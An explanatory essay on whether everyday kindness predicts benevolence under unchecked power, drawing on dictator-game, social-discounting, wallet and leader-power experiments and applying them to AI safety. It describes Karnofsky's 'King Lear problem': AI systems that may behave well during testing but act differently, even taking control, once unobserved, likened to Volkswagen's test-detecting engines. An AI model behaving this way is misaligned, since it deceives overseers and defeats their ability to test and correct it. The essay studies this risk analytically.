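# Everyday kindness and benevolence under vast power: does one show the other?

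## Two claims about human kindness

Most people treat those around them well most of the time. People have long asked, about kings and dictators, whether such kindness predicts how someone would behave with power that nobody could check. The question has come up again in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers hope to make very capable machines safe by copying human minds or by building in the drives that make humans sociable.

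Suppose a school caretaker called Maria drives an elderly neighbour to hospital appointments, lends out her tools, and once crossed town to return a stranger's wallet. She then becomes ruler of the world. No court, army or rival can stop her, and she can stay in power for as long as she likes. How much can we conclude from her earlier kindness about how she would rule?

She is the same woman, but her past kindness may not show that she will go on looking after people, because she has only ever been kind as someone whom others could refuse, gossip about or report to the police. *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, poses a modern version of the puzzle. Suppose that the reader, or a respected AI safety researcher such as Paul Christiano, became a computer program able to improve and modify itself. Would that person's goals end up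 damaging humanity too? The post suggests that the main danger lies in superhuman ability, whoever has it.

The *everyday claim* is that people are usually kind or fair to others in ordinary settings, where stakes are modest and others can respond. The *power claim* is that a person or human-like mind would remain benevolent with *vast power*, meaning enough ability to get its way that no other person or group could stop, punish or replace it. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other without contradiction. For example, a woman who is curt with her neighbours might turn out to be a mild ruler.

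Good evidence supports the claim about everyday kindness. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, filmed home and village life among speakers of eight languages on five continents. They identified 1,100 moments when someone needed small, immediate help, such as getting a pot off the fire, which occurred about once every 2.3 minutes. People helped roughly seven times as often as they refused, whether or not the other person was a relative, and those who refused usually gave a reason. People are fairly kind to strangers too. According to the World Happiness Report's *Caring and sharing*, lost wallets are returned much more often than people expect, and helping strangers was still 18% more common in 2024 than in 2017–19.

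All of this is *prosocial behaviour*, meaning action that benefits others, whatever the motive. The claim about power depends on the motive, which the films do not establish. Rossi and colleagues point out that each favour takes little effort, but that people decide whether to help repeatedly and in public, and that these decisions affect their reputation and the help they get later. Even a person who cared about nobody would therefore have reason to pass the knife.

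### What changes between the two cases

| Condition | Maria among her neighbours | Maria with vast power |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | She knows most of the people she affects | Nearly all of them are strangers, and many are not yet born |
| Accountability | Others can detect, judge, refuse or punish what she does | Others may still judge her, but to no effect |
| Dependence | She will need a favour herself one day | She needs nobody's goodwill |
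| Stakes | An afternoon and some petrol | The lives and liberty of billions |
| Range of options | Lend the drill or keep it | Rewrite any law, move any border, shape what people come to believe |
| Duration | A mistake lasts a day and she can apologise | A mistake may last for centuries, with no successor to undo it |
| Copying or altering herself | Impossible | Possible, if she runs on a computer |

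Some of these changes count in Maria's favour. Much human cruelty comes from fear and scarcity, and a ruler who fears and needs nothing has less reason to hurt anyone. But the loss of accountability removes whatever part of her good conduct depended on it, and nobody, including Maria, knows how large that part is. Her wider range of options also makes it harder to act well, because moral skill depends partly on role. A good neighbour may make a poor judge or general. People have had centuries to work out what those jobs require, but they have had no practice in ruling everything well.

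Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem a *distribution shift*, a change from the situations in which a disposition was formed or tested to situations of a different kind. A driver who learned on dry roads faces one when first driving on ice, but can practise in an empty car park. For Maria, all seven conditions change at once, and she can't practise in the same way because a trial run that someone could call off would still leave her accountable.

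### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, named the *King Lear problem* in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes. The problem is that how someone treats people who have power over them is little evidence of how they will treat those people once the power is reversed. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him while he is deciding what to leave them. Once they have his power, they show their contempt for him.

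Karnofsky had AI systems in mind. While developers are testing a system, they decide whether to modify, shut down or release it. Later, many such systems may be at work throughout the economy with a chance to take control for good. If a system can tell those two situations apart, it may behave differently in each, and there is no clear way to test the later one in advance. He compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engines ran their emission controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Independent road tests, he guesses, helped regulators catch Volkswagen, but nobody can safely give an AI system absolute power to see how it behaves.

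He distinguishes this from what he calls the Lance Armstrong problem, the difficulty of telling good behaviour from a good performance of it, named after the cyclist who hid his doping for years. Lear's elder daughters were performing, so the play illustrates both problems. The sincere case is more interesting for the claim about power. Maria really does like her neighbours, but it is unclear whether that would still guide her if nothing else constrained her. Karnofsky suggests that if researchers could be sure an AI system never deceived them, they could simply ask whether a given system would disempower humans. That would help less with Maria, who could answer honestly and still be wrong about herself.

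Lear's third daughter, Cordelia, refuses to flatter him and loses her inheritance. She marries the King of France and returns with an army to rescue her father. So the play does not show that power corrupts everyone. Lear's mistake was to set a test that could not tell his daughters apart, or that ranked them in the wrong order.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak a test kindness to neighbours can be. Suppose that half of all people would rule benevolently, and that 95% of them are kind neighbours. Suppose also that 80% of people who would rule badly are kind neighbours, since they too have reasons to get on with the family next door and may sincerely like them. Learning that Maria is kind to her neighbours should then raise an observer's estimate of the chance that she would rule well from 50% to only about 54%, while learning that she is cruel to them should lower it to 20%.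 Her kindness is weak evidence because nearly everyone is kind to their neighbours, including most people who would rule badly.

The problem is less severe for humans than for machines in one respect. Parents, employers, prison officers and presidents have all held some power over somebody, and other people have seen how they used it. None of them had vast power, but they were much closer to it than Maria is.

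### Four standards of benevolence

People who argue over whether someone would "stay benevolent" often mean different things by the phrase. The least demanding standard is that Maria does not kill or enslave anyone. A stricter one is that she leaves others free to run their own lives, including in ways she dislikes. A standard might also require her to give the power back to institutions that could then overrule her. The most ambitious standard is that she uses the power to bring about a very good future.

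One of these can come without the others. A ruler bent on a splendid future may keep power for a century and leave people little freedom in the meantime, while one who resigns in the first week may hand the world to somebody worse. They also require different qualities. Someone with the resources of a whole planet would give up almost nothing by sparing people's lives, so even faint compassion might be enough, but building a very good future takes judgement that many kind people lack.

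*Uploading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, shows how much the choice of standard matters. It concludes that not even the best human, copied into a computer, would be safe to trust with superhuman abilities. Part of the reasoning is that a properly aligned agent would have to be more selfless than the most devoted parent. Maria would fail that standard, but she could do so and still leave everybody alive and free. The other part of the argument is harder to dismiss, and it applies at every standard, including the lowest. Societies rely partly on an elaborate legal system to keep people of ordinary ability civilised, and a superhuman Maria would be beyond its reach.

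### Emulated people and brain-like machines

*Whole brain emulation*, or uploading, means running a computer process that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, reproduced at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a program that imitated Maria's diary could sound kind without sharing any of the causes of her kindness.

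Nobody is close to emulating a human. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), the most advanced model of a whole animal is of a tiny worm, and it reproduces basic movements but cannot learn. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is likely a few decades away. Much more capable AI could shorten that, though the 2026 post expects it to take at least a year or so even with superintelligent help.

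*Brain-like AGI* is a hypothetical machine that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can, using learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain but without copying any particular person. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate drives centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Together these drives act as a reward function, the part of a learning system that marks some outcomes as good and others as bad. A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, and its programmers could put whatever they wanted in it. Byrnes expects that the wrong code would produce a machine callously indifferent to human welfare. In an earlier post in the series, *What's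 the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), he says his baseline expectation is "radically nonhuman motivations".

### The inference, premise by premise

The route from Maria's hospital trips to a trustworthy ruler, human or machine, runs through five premises:

1. People are reliably kind in ordinary life.
2. Their kindness expresses values they hold, and not only the circumstances they live in.
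3. Those values survive the gain of power.
4. Acting on those values at enormous scale is good for others.
5. An emulation, or a machine built on human social drives, would have the same values.

If Maria stays in her own body, the last premise isn't needed. Someone who thinks each of the other four is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is about a 41% chance that all four are true. Adding the fifth at 80% lowers that to about 33%. Confidence in the everyday claim alone therefore gives only limited support to the claim about vast power. That claim could still be true if a premise fails, since a ruler whose kindness was mostly habit might keep the habit.

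Researchers can use observation and surveys to study whether people are reliably kind in ordinary life. There is strong evidence that most people are, but weaker evidence that any particular person is. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note on who might seize control of the world, stresses how much people vary in kindness.

To find out whether kindness expresses values, researchers have to remove the circumstances that encourage it and see how much kindness remains. They can let people give anonymously, raise the price of giving, or make the recipient a stranger instead of a friend. Lost wallets are useful because a finder can often keep the money without being seen.

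The history of rulers and experiments that put one person in charge of another provide evidence about whether values survive the gain of power. So does the way people treat animals, since animals can neither vote nor retaliate. All of this evidence involves power well short of vast, so applying it to Maria means extrapolating.

There is little data on the effects of acting at enormous scale, but much argument. Maria would have to decide, for instance, how much freedom to leave to people who might use it to build weapons capable of killing everyone. Too little freedom would be tyranny and too much could end the world, and being fond of people does not settle how much to allow. Some writers also hold that slightly wrong values give terrible results when pursued hard enough, a thesis known as value fragility.

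Whether a machine would share a person's values is a question for neuroscience and engineering, and the answer depends on which of the two kinds of machine it is. An emulation starts out with Maria's values if the copy is good enough, though it might run faster than she did or exist in thousands of copies. A brain-like AGI has human social drives only if its builders work out what those drives are and write them in. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he took up the subject because he hoped AI models given human thought and behaviour would act more in line with human values. He is now less certain of that, given how fast AI is developing.

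## How kindness varies with closeness, cost and being watched

Experimenters have tried to separate people's values from their circumstances by changing one circumstance at a time. They usually use small sums of money, which are easy to count and hide.

### Closeness

Most people would give up more for a sister than for someone whose name they barely know. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured how fast this willingness falls. They asked people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, running from the dearest friend or relative at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. For several places on the list, they then worked out the most money each participant would forgo so that the person in that place could have $75. The amounts followed a hyperbola:

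v = V/(1 + kN)

Here N is the other person's place on the list, and v is the most the participant would give up for them. V is the amount for someone at zero distance, and k sets how steeply generosity falls. Psychologists call this fall *social discounting* because curves of the same shape describe how people value money less when it is delayed or uncertain.

If V is $75 and k is 0.05, round figures close to those found in such experiments, a person would forgo about $71 for the closest person on the list, $50 for the 10th and $12.50 for the 100th.

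The curve can't be trusted for the whole of humanity, because participants ranked only people they could picture, and nobody can say whether a stranger in Peru is number 3 billion or number 5 billion. Extended that far, the curve puts v at less than a millionth of a dollar for N = 8 billion. Added up, it implies that a person would give up about $30,000 for everyone on Earth to receive $75, with the nearest hundred people accounting for nearly $2,700 of that. Other curves would fit the first hundred places about as well, and one of them might level off at a small fixed concern for any human being. A floor of $1 a head would hardly show at the 100th place, but over 8 billion people it would come to $8 billion, far more than the rest of the sum. Rulers also seldom deal with their subjects one by one. They make laws for whole categories of people, and their principles may matter more there than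 their affections.

Some people's generosity falls much less with social distance. In 2017 Kruti Vekaria and colleagues at Georgetown University gave a task of this kind to 21 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and 39 matched controls (Hospital + Healthcare, *Love thy stranger*, 2017). The donors were far more generous to people low on their lists. Georgetown University (2017) reports that donors placed strangers at the same distance as everyone else did, but cared more about what happened to them. On that account, donors do not feel towards strangers as other people feel towards friends, a possibility Kalenscher (2017) raised in a commentary published alongside the study.

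A larger comparison, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (2023), supports the finding. In its model, the natural logarithm of k was 1.33 lower for people who gave a kidney to a stranger than for ordinary adults, so their k was about a quarter as large. In the example above, that would raise the sacrifice for the 100th person from $12.50 to about $32. Liver donors and humanitarian aid workers also had flatter curves. Heroic rescuers did not differ reliably from ordinary adults, though the estimate for them was imprecise. A person may therefore risk her life for a stranger on the spot without having unusually wide concern for strangers in general.

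Experiments with money may also understate how much people care about distant others. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose between a pain for themselves and a pain for somebody else, one more severe than the other. They gave the pain to the other person 40% of the time when that person was the closest on their list, 50% when the person was 5th and 57% when the person was 45th. Concern fell with distance, but participants still came fairly close to treating the 45th person's pain like their own. If that carries over to larger matters, a ruler's reluctance to hurt people may weaken less with distance than her willingness to give them things.

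Cost matters as well. *Social discounting and delay discounting* (2007) found that generosity falls more steeply with social distance when the sum is larger. Much of this research uses imaginary money, which might make people appear more generous than they are. *Incentivising the Social Discounting Task* (Booysen, Moloi and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 117 undergraduates to real or imaginary payments and found only weak evidence that the difference affected how altruistic they appeared. Imagining an audience seems to have a clearer effect. People asked to picture the recipient watching each choice gave up more than people who expected to stay anonymous.

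### Nobody watching

In a *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one person, the "dictator", some money, often $10, and asks how much of it to pass to a stranger. The stranger has no say and never learns who the dictator was, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. People who cared only about their own money would pass on nothing. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred such experiments, dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, and 36% of them gave nothing.

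In most of these games the experimenter knows who gave what, even though the stranger may not. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, kept the experimenter from knowing too. They prepared 14 plain envelopes for each session. Twelve held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. Each dictator took an envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard box, and pocketed any mixture of bills and slips that left ten pieces behind. All the envelopes therefore came back equally thick. Because two of them had never contained money, an envelope full of paper did not prove that a dictator had kept all the money.

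Of 36 dictators, two-thirds left nothing and 84% left at most a dollar. Two split the money equally, and one left $9. In the ordinary version of the game, about a fifth gave $4 or more. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games comes mainly from concern about what other people will think.

That claim is somewhat stronger than the later evidence supports. In 1996, three of the same researchers tested four levels of anonymity. Giving broadly followed the order they had predicted, but most of the differences between levels were not statistically significant, according to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) noted that people with complete control and anonymity still shared in about 40% of cases.

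Cherry and colleagues then had dictators earn the money before dividing it. When these dictators decided unseen, nearly all of them kept everything. Hoffman and colleagues had similarly found that, with an audience present, dictators who won their position in a general knowledge quiz gave less than those who got it by chance. A ruler who had worked hard for her power might be just as reluctant to share its rewards.

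### Quiet exits and convenient ignorance

An anonymous dictator can still imagine the stranger's disappointment. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let dictators avoid that too. The dictators first divided $10, then learned that they could instead take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game. A purely selfish person should refuse, because keeping the full $10 pays more. A person who cares about the stranger should also refuse, because she could keep $9 and give the stranger the other dollar. But 20 of 61 dictators took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had first chosen to give something.

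In a private version of the game, the stranger would receive any gift as an unexplained addition to a payment for another task. Only 1 of 24 dictators took the exit, since no one expected anything from them. But 13 still gave money. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 when strangers knew about the game, though with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

Dana and colleagues expressed the wish to meet expectations in a formula adapted from a model of tipping taxi drivers:

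U = X − m − α|μ − m|

U is how well off the dictator feels, X is the money she starts with, m is her gift, μ is the amount she thinks the stranger expects, and α is how much a mismatch with that expectation bothers her. Suppose she has $10 and thinks the stranger expects $5. Giving nothing leaves her at 10 − 5α and giving $5 leaves her at 5, so she gives only if α is above 1. Taking the exit leaves her at 9, because the stranger doesn't know about the game and so expects nothing. Anyone with an α above 0.2 should therefore prefer to leave, including everyone who would otherwise have given.

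Yet 26 of the 43 givers stayed and paid. Fear of disappointing a stranger cannot have been their only motive, though some may have stayed because the experimenter could see their choice. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, ruled out that explanation in their own game by hiding dictators' choices from the experimenter in every version. In one version, the recipients also did not know they were part of an experiment, and dictators gave about as much as in the standard double-blind game. Koch and Normann concluded that people who still give in such settings do so for reasons of their own.

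In Plato's story, a shepherd named Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder the king and take the throne. Dana and colleagues take the story to suggest that invisibility frees people to do wrong more than invincibility does, because someone whom nobody can punish may still hate being despised. This is mildly reassuring about Maria, whose vast power would make her invincible while billions of people watched her. But she could also control what they found out, and choose to spend her days among people who admired her.

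People can also avoid finding out whether their choices hurt others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, offered dictators a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. When dictators could see that taking the $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, 74% gave up the extra dollar. In another treatment, the stranger's payoffs were hidden, and the $6 option was equally likely to be better or worse for the stranger. Dictators could click a button for free to find out which, but many never did. Among all the dictators in this treatment for whom the $6 option was worse for the stranger, only 38% gave up the extra dollar.

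This result has held up, with qualifications. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reviewed the experiments that followed and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants in 14 studies, or 45%, chose not to look, compared with 44% in the original. People have stayed ignorant under double-blind conditions and even when ignorance cost them money. But the rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies, and experiments in Norway found no such effect. Some participants were probably inattentive. Far fewer people remain ignorant when they have to actively choose ignorance than when it is the default.

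A ruler doesn't see most of what her orders do, so by default she is ignorant of any harm they cause. She would have to look for it, and the people around her might not encourage her to. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when all their peers share it. Unlike Maria, who doesn't choose her neighbours' opinions, a ruler can choose advisers who share hers.

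### When taking is allowed

In an ordinary dictator game, the worst the dictator can do is keep all the money. Maria the ruler could also take what other people already have. List (2007) added that option in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. The dictator and a stranger each received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to divide. Some dictators could only give, while others could also take either $1 or as much as $5 from the stranger. In a final version, both players first earned their money by sorting and handling letters for a charity appeal for half an hour.

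| Dictator's options | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

When dictators could also take a dollar from the stranger, the proportion who gave fell by half. This is hard to explain if gifts come from a steady wish for the stranger to have more, because dictators could ignore the new option and give as before. List suggests that people judge what is decent by the options they have. Leaving the stranger with nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give or keep, so a decent person gives a little, but it seems decent enough once they can also take the stranger's money.

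Other researchers have repeated the main result. In a 2013 experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, the share of givers fell from 74% to 34%. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect from the option to take because of a coding problem, but a 2014 reanalysis found a clear negative effect, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replication research. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, tested students in the Czech city of Brno and saw the share fall from 64% to 42%, just short of the usual threshold for significance. On average, the dictators in their study thought recipients expected a gift worth about €1 when only giving was allowed, and a loss of about 70 cents when taking was also allowed.

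In another version, recipients chose whether to enter the game, somewhat as people in real life ask for help. The option to take then made little difference, with 50% giving when they could only give and 43% when they could also take. Generosity might therefore be steadier in realistic settings than in artificial ones. The evidence is thin, though, because a direct test of whether voluntary entry weakened the effect of the option to take found no significant result.

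These results don't show that most people take all they can. List's dictators often stopped short of the most selfish choice, and when both sides had worked for their money, 66% neither gave nor took. About two-thirds of the Brno students whose recipients had no choice about playing took less than the maximum. A ruler's options range from making every family rich to taking all they own. If she judges herself against that range, she may leave people in peace and feel generous for doing so. That would meet the lowest standard of benevolence and perhaps the next one up, but someone who thinks mere restraint is generous is unlikely to work hard for a very good future.

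### Wallets and windfalls

In laboratory games, a professor gives people money and asks them to share it. This seldom happens in ordinary life, so players may be guessing at the rules more than showing their character. People appeared kinder in two large studies outside the laboratory.

For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel André Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, hotel, museum or police station, claimed to have found it outside, asked the employee to deal with it and left. The wallets were clear plastic, so the employee could see a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some wallets also contained the equivalent of about $13.

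Employees contacted the owner of a wallet without money 40% of the time and the owner of one with money 51% of the time. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the rate rose to 72% for wallets with about $94. Employees seemed to become more honest as the temptation grew, apparently in part because keeping more money feels more like theft and would make them ashamed of themselves. Concern for the owner also played a part. A key is valuable only to its owner, and in the same three countries employees were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key.

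The employees were only partly anonymous, since the assistant had watched them accept the wallet at work but nobody had taken their names. The method may also have undercounted honest people. When Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in China, they found that an employee can keep a wallet safe for its owner without sending an email. Returning a wallet also differs from giving a gift, because the employee only had to respect someone else's property. Most dictators did the same once both sides had earned their money.

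The other study involved much more money. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Ryan Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) followed 200 people in seven countries, rich and poor, who had each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors to spend on nearly anything. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including almost $1,700 in gifts to charity. Half had to post their spending on Twitter and the rest had to keep it private. The researchers expected publicity to increase generosity, but the two groups were about equally generous.

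That counts against the idea that kindness is a show for an audience, though the private group still reported its spending to the researchers. All 200 participants had also just received an unusual windfall that someone else had paid for, which might make anyone want to share some of it. Closeness still mattered, since charities received only about a quarter of what people spent on others, and much of the rest went to family and friends.

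### Averages and individuals

People sometimes make sacrifices to be kind even when no one is watching, so the second premise, that kindness expresses values people hold, is at least partly true. No single figure can measure how far it is true, because details that should not matter to a person with settled values, such as an option she need not use or a button she need not press, can halve the number of people who act generously.

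These results are mostly averages over groups, and Maria is one person. If 40% of people give when nobody is watching, it could be that the same 40% would nearly always give, or that almost everyone would give on some days and not on others. In the first case, a careful search might find someone whose kindness didn't depend on her circumstances, but in the second, no such person would exist. We can't tell from most of the experiments which is true, because each participant makes one decision under one set of conditions.

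People who had donated a kidney to a stranger were also unusually generous in an unrelated task about money, which suggests that some people are consistently more generous than others. Such people are rare, and easiest to recognise after they have done something most of their neighbours would not.

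## Experiments on giving people power

The experiments described so far removed a generous person's audience or changed what she gave up by being generous. Other researchers have given people power over someone else and recorded how they used it. Their results bear on the third premise, that a person's values persist when she gains power.

Lord Acton, a nineteenth-century historian, wrote that power tends to corrupt, which implies that ruling would make Maria a worse person. In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed instead that power works mainly by removing restraint. According to their *approach-inhibition theory*, people with power go after what they want because they have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can punish them. Those without it face threats and have to mind what others think, so they hold back.

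If power corrupts, people in general should behave worse once they have it. If power only removes restraint, their behaviour should differ more, with generous people giving more and greedy people taking more, and the average might hardly change. A ruler who had been good to her neighbours out of affection would still treat people well, while one who had only needed their help would stop. In that case the third premise would be fairly safe, but the argument would depend heavily on the second, that kindness expresses values people hold.

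But the theory also predicts that powerful people will more often treat others as a means to their own ends. Keltner has since gone further. In PBS's *The science behind why power corrupts* (2016), he argues that people who gain power lose the skills that won it for them and take more than their fair share. If so, Maria's character might get worse in office even if it hadn't changed after her first week.

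*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, combined 1,712 results from 269,534 people and found good support for the theory. Powerful people paid more attention to rewards, felt better and acted with less restraint, and their feelings explained more of their behaviour than their thinking did. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine, arguing that power strengthens what is already there. The studies linked power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, rash decisions and sexual harassment.

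Having power and feeling powerful may have different effects. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined results from 154 papers and found that feeling powerful explained behaviour better than actual power did. Actual power was associated with bolder behaviour to the extent that it made people feel powerful. Apart from that feeling, it was associated with greater restraint. One possible reason is that people in authority usually have duties and are checked on whether they perform them, whereas Maria would hold her position with nobody checking on her.

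### Leader games

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues adapted the dictator game to give students real power over each other's pay. One person, the leader, set the payments for herself and her followers, who had no say.

For the first experiment, the researchers picked 162 leaders at random from 478 business students at a Swiss university. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. She could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 more for herself while her followers lost 60, which left the group poorer. Some leaders had one follower and others had three, who shared the loss. Some also had a fourth option, to take 150 points while their followers lost 180.

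An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and three options took extra money at the group's expense. Having either more followers or a fourth option raised that to about 60%, and having both raised it to 78%.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether people would break a standard they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students voted on what a responsible leader should do. The default split won 81% of the votes, the more generous split 16% and the selfish one 3%. The researchers announced these results to everyone. Then 168 leaders each made five decisions in each of three stages. All began with one follower. A randomly chosen 72 gained two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third, while the others carried on as before.

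Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among those who had said so, 47% of low-power leaders never took extra money in the last two stages, compared with 19% of high-power leaders. About half of the high-power leaders took it at least half the time, compared with a fifth of the low-power leaders. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would act selfishly at every opportunity in a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%, while for low-power leaders it stayed close to 14%.

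More than half of the low-power leaders broke their word at least once, so what people said about fair conduct was a poor guide to their behavior even before their power grew. Students who scored well on a questionnaire about honesty took less to begin with, but their selfish choices rose just as readily as other people's when they gained power. Power had its strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone, which the researchers measured in saliva.

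Bendahan and colleagues describe the leader's choice with a formula, given here in slightly simplified notation:

U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

In this model, U is how well off the leader feels, L is the money she starts with, x is how many steps she goes in taking more, and l is what she gains from each step. The norm, n, is the most that others would accept. Each step past the norm causes her guilt or shame of c(p), which depends on her power, p. Suppose each step earns her 5 points. If a step past the norm causes guilt worth 6 points, she stops at the norm. If power reduces that guilt to 4 points, she takes as much as she can.

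The results could be the same even if the leaders' consciences never changed. A leader might feel a fixed amount of guilt, worth 80 points, whenever she breaks the norm. She would then refuse to break it for 50 points but agree for the 150 that the fourth option offers. The extra followers may also have made selfishness feel milder, because when three people share a loss of 60 points, each loses only 20. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it with leaders who raid public funds, taking little from each taxpayer but a great deal in total. Maria would stand to gain much more, and billions of subjects would share the losses, so her conduct could get worse even if her values stayed the same.

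In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the one-decision game at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. Their selfishness scale scores the generous option as more selfish than the default, so counting the choices directly is clearer.

| Leader's power | Took extra money: Bendahan and colleagues (model estimates) | Took extra money: Giurge and colleagues (counts) |
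|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with more options again acted more selfishly, but leaders with more followers did not. Having more followers may still have affected how leaders thought, since those with three followers put less weight on justice and the common good in a test of moral reasoning. Even the effect of options is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. They suggest that leaders may take less when they can tell who their followers are. That would fit the evidence on closeness, but a result that depends on excluding 14 people needs repeating.

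In this second version of the game, 30 leaders had three followers and four options. Sixteen of them took nothing extra, and 11 of those gave up money to make their followers better off.

### Whose kindness survives

If power mainly removes restraint, its effect should depend on who receives it. *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, 2001) compared people with a *communal* orientation, who respond to what others need, with people with an *exchange* orientation, who keep track of what they give and get back. The researchers brought power to mind without mentioning it, using words in one experiment and the surroundings in two others. In one of those two, students sat either in a professor's chair behind the desk or in the visitor's chair in front of it. Reminders of power led communal people to act more responsibly towards others,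 and exchange-minded people to look after themselves.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found a similar split in a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment. They measured *moral identity*, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

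The effect of power may depend on what a person is thinking about as well as on her character. Grigorios Lamprinakos, a marketing researcher at the University of Birmingham, reported with colleagues in 2024 that power can increase or decrease cheating, because it gives people confidence in whatever they were already thinking. A ruler who took office with good intentions might pursue them more firmly, but she would also be more confident in a bad idea that came to her later.

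These findings support trusting Maria if she is the right kind of person, but they are hard to reconcile with the results for the Swiss leaders, whose honesty did not protect them. Perhaps honesty and moral identity are different traits, or perhaps sitting in a professor's chair tempts people less than the chance to pocket a classmate's money. The explanation matters because someone choosing a ruler by questionnaire would need to know which trait to look for. They would also have to worry about candidates who want the job and can guess the right answers.

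### Remembered power

In many studies of power, researchers ask participants to write about a time when they had power over somebody, instead of giving them any. They then compare these participants with people who wrote about being powerless. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, criticise this kind of *priming* because participants may guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Remembering power may also affect people differently from having it.

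Some well-known findings about power have not been replicated. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who recalled having power became worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychology experiments at about 20 universities, found no such effect in 2016. Another claim was that standing in an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone and makes people take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 people in 2015, the pose made participants feel more powerful but did not change their hormones or their willingness to take risks.

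Neither failure concerns generosity directly. But Bendahan and colleagues had cited the work on perspective as one reason to expect power to corrupt, so its failure weakens that explanation, though not their evidence of how the leaders behaved.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results, covering 14,871 people, from experiments that briefly made participants feel powerful. Overall, power had no significant effect on prosocial behaviour. Individual results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, which would fit with power making some people more prosocial and others less, but small, noisy experiments would also produce this spread.

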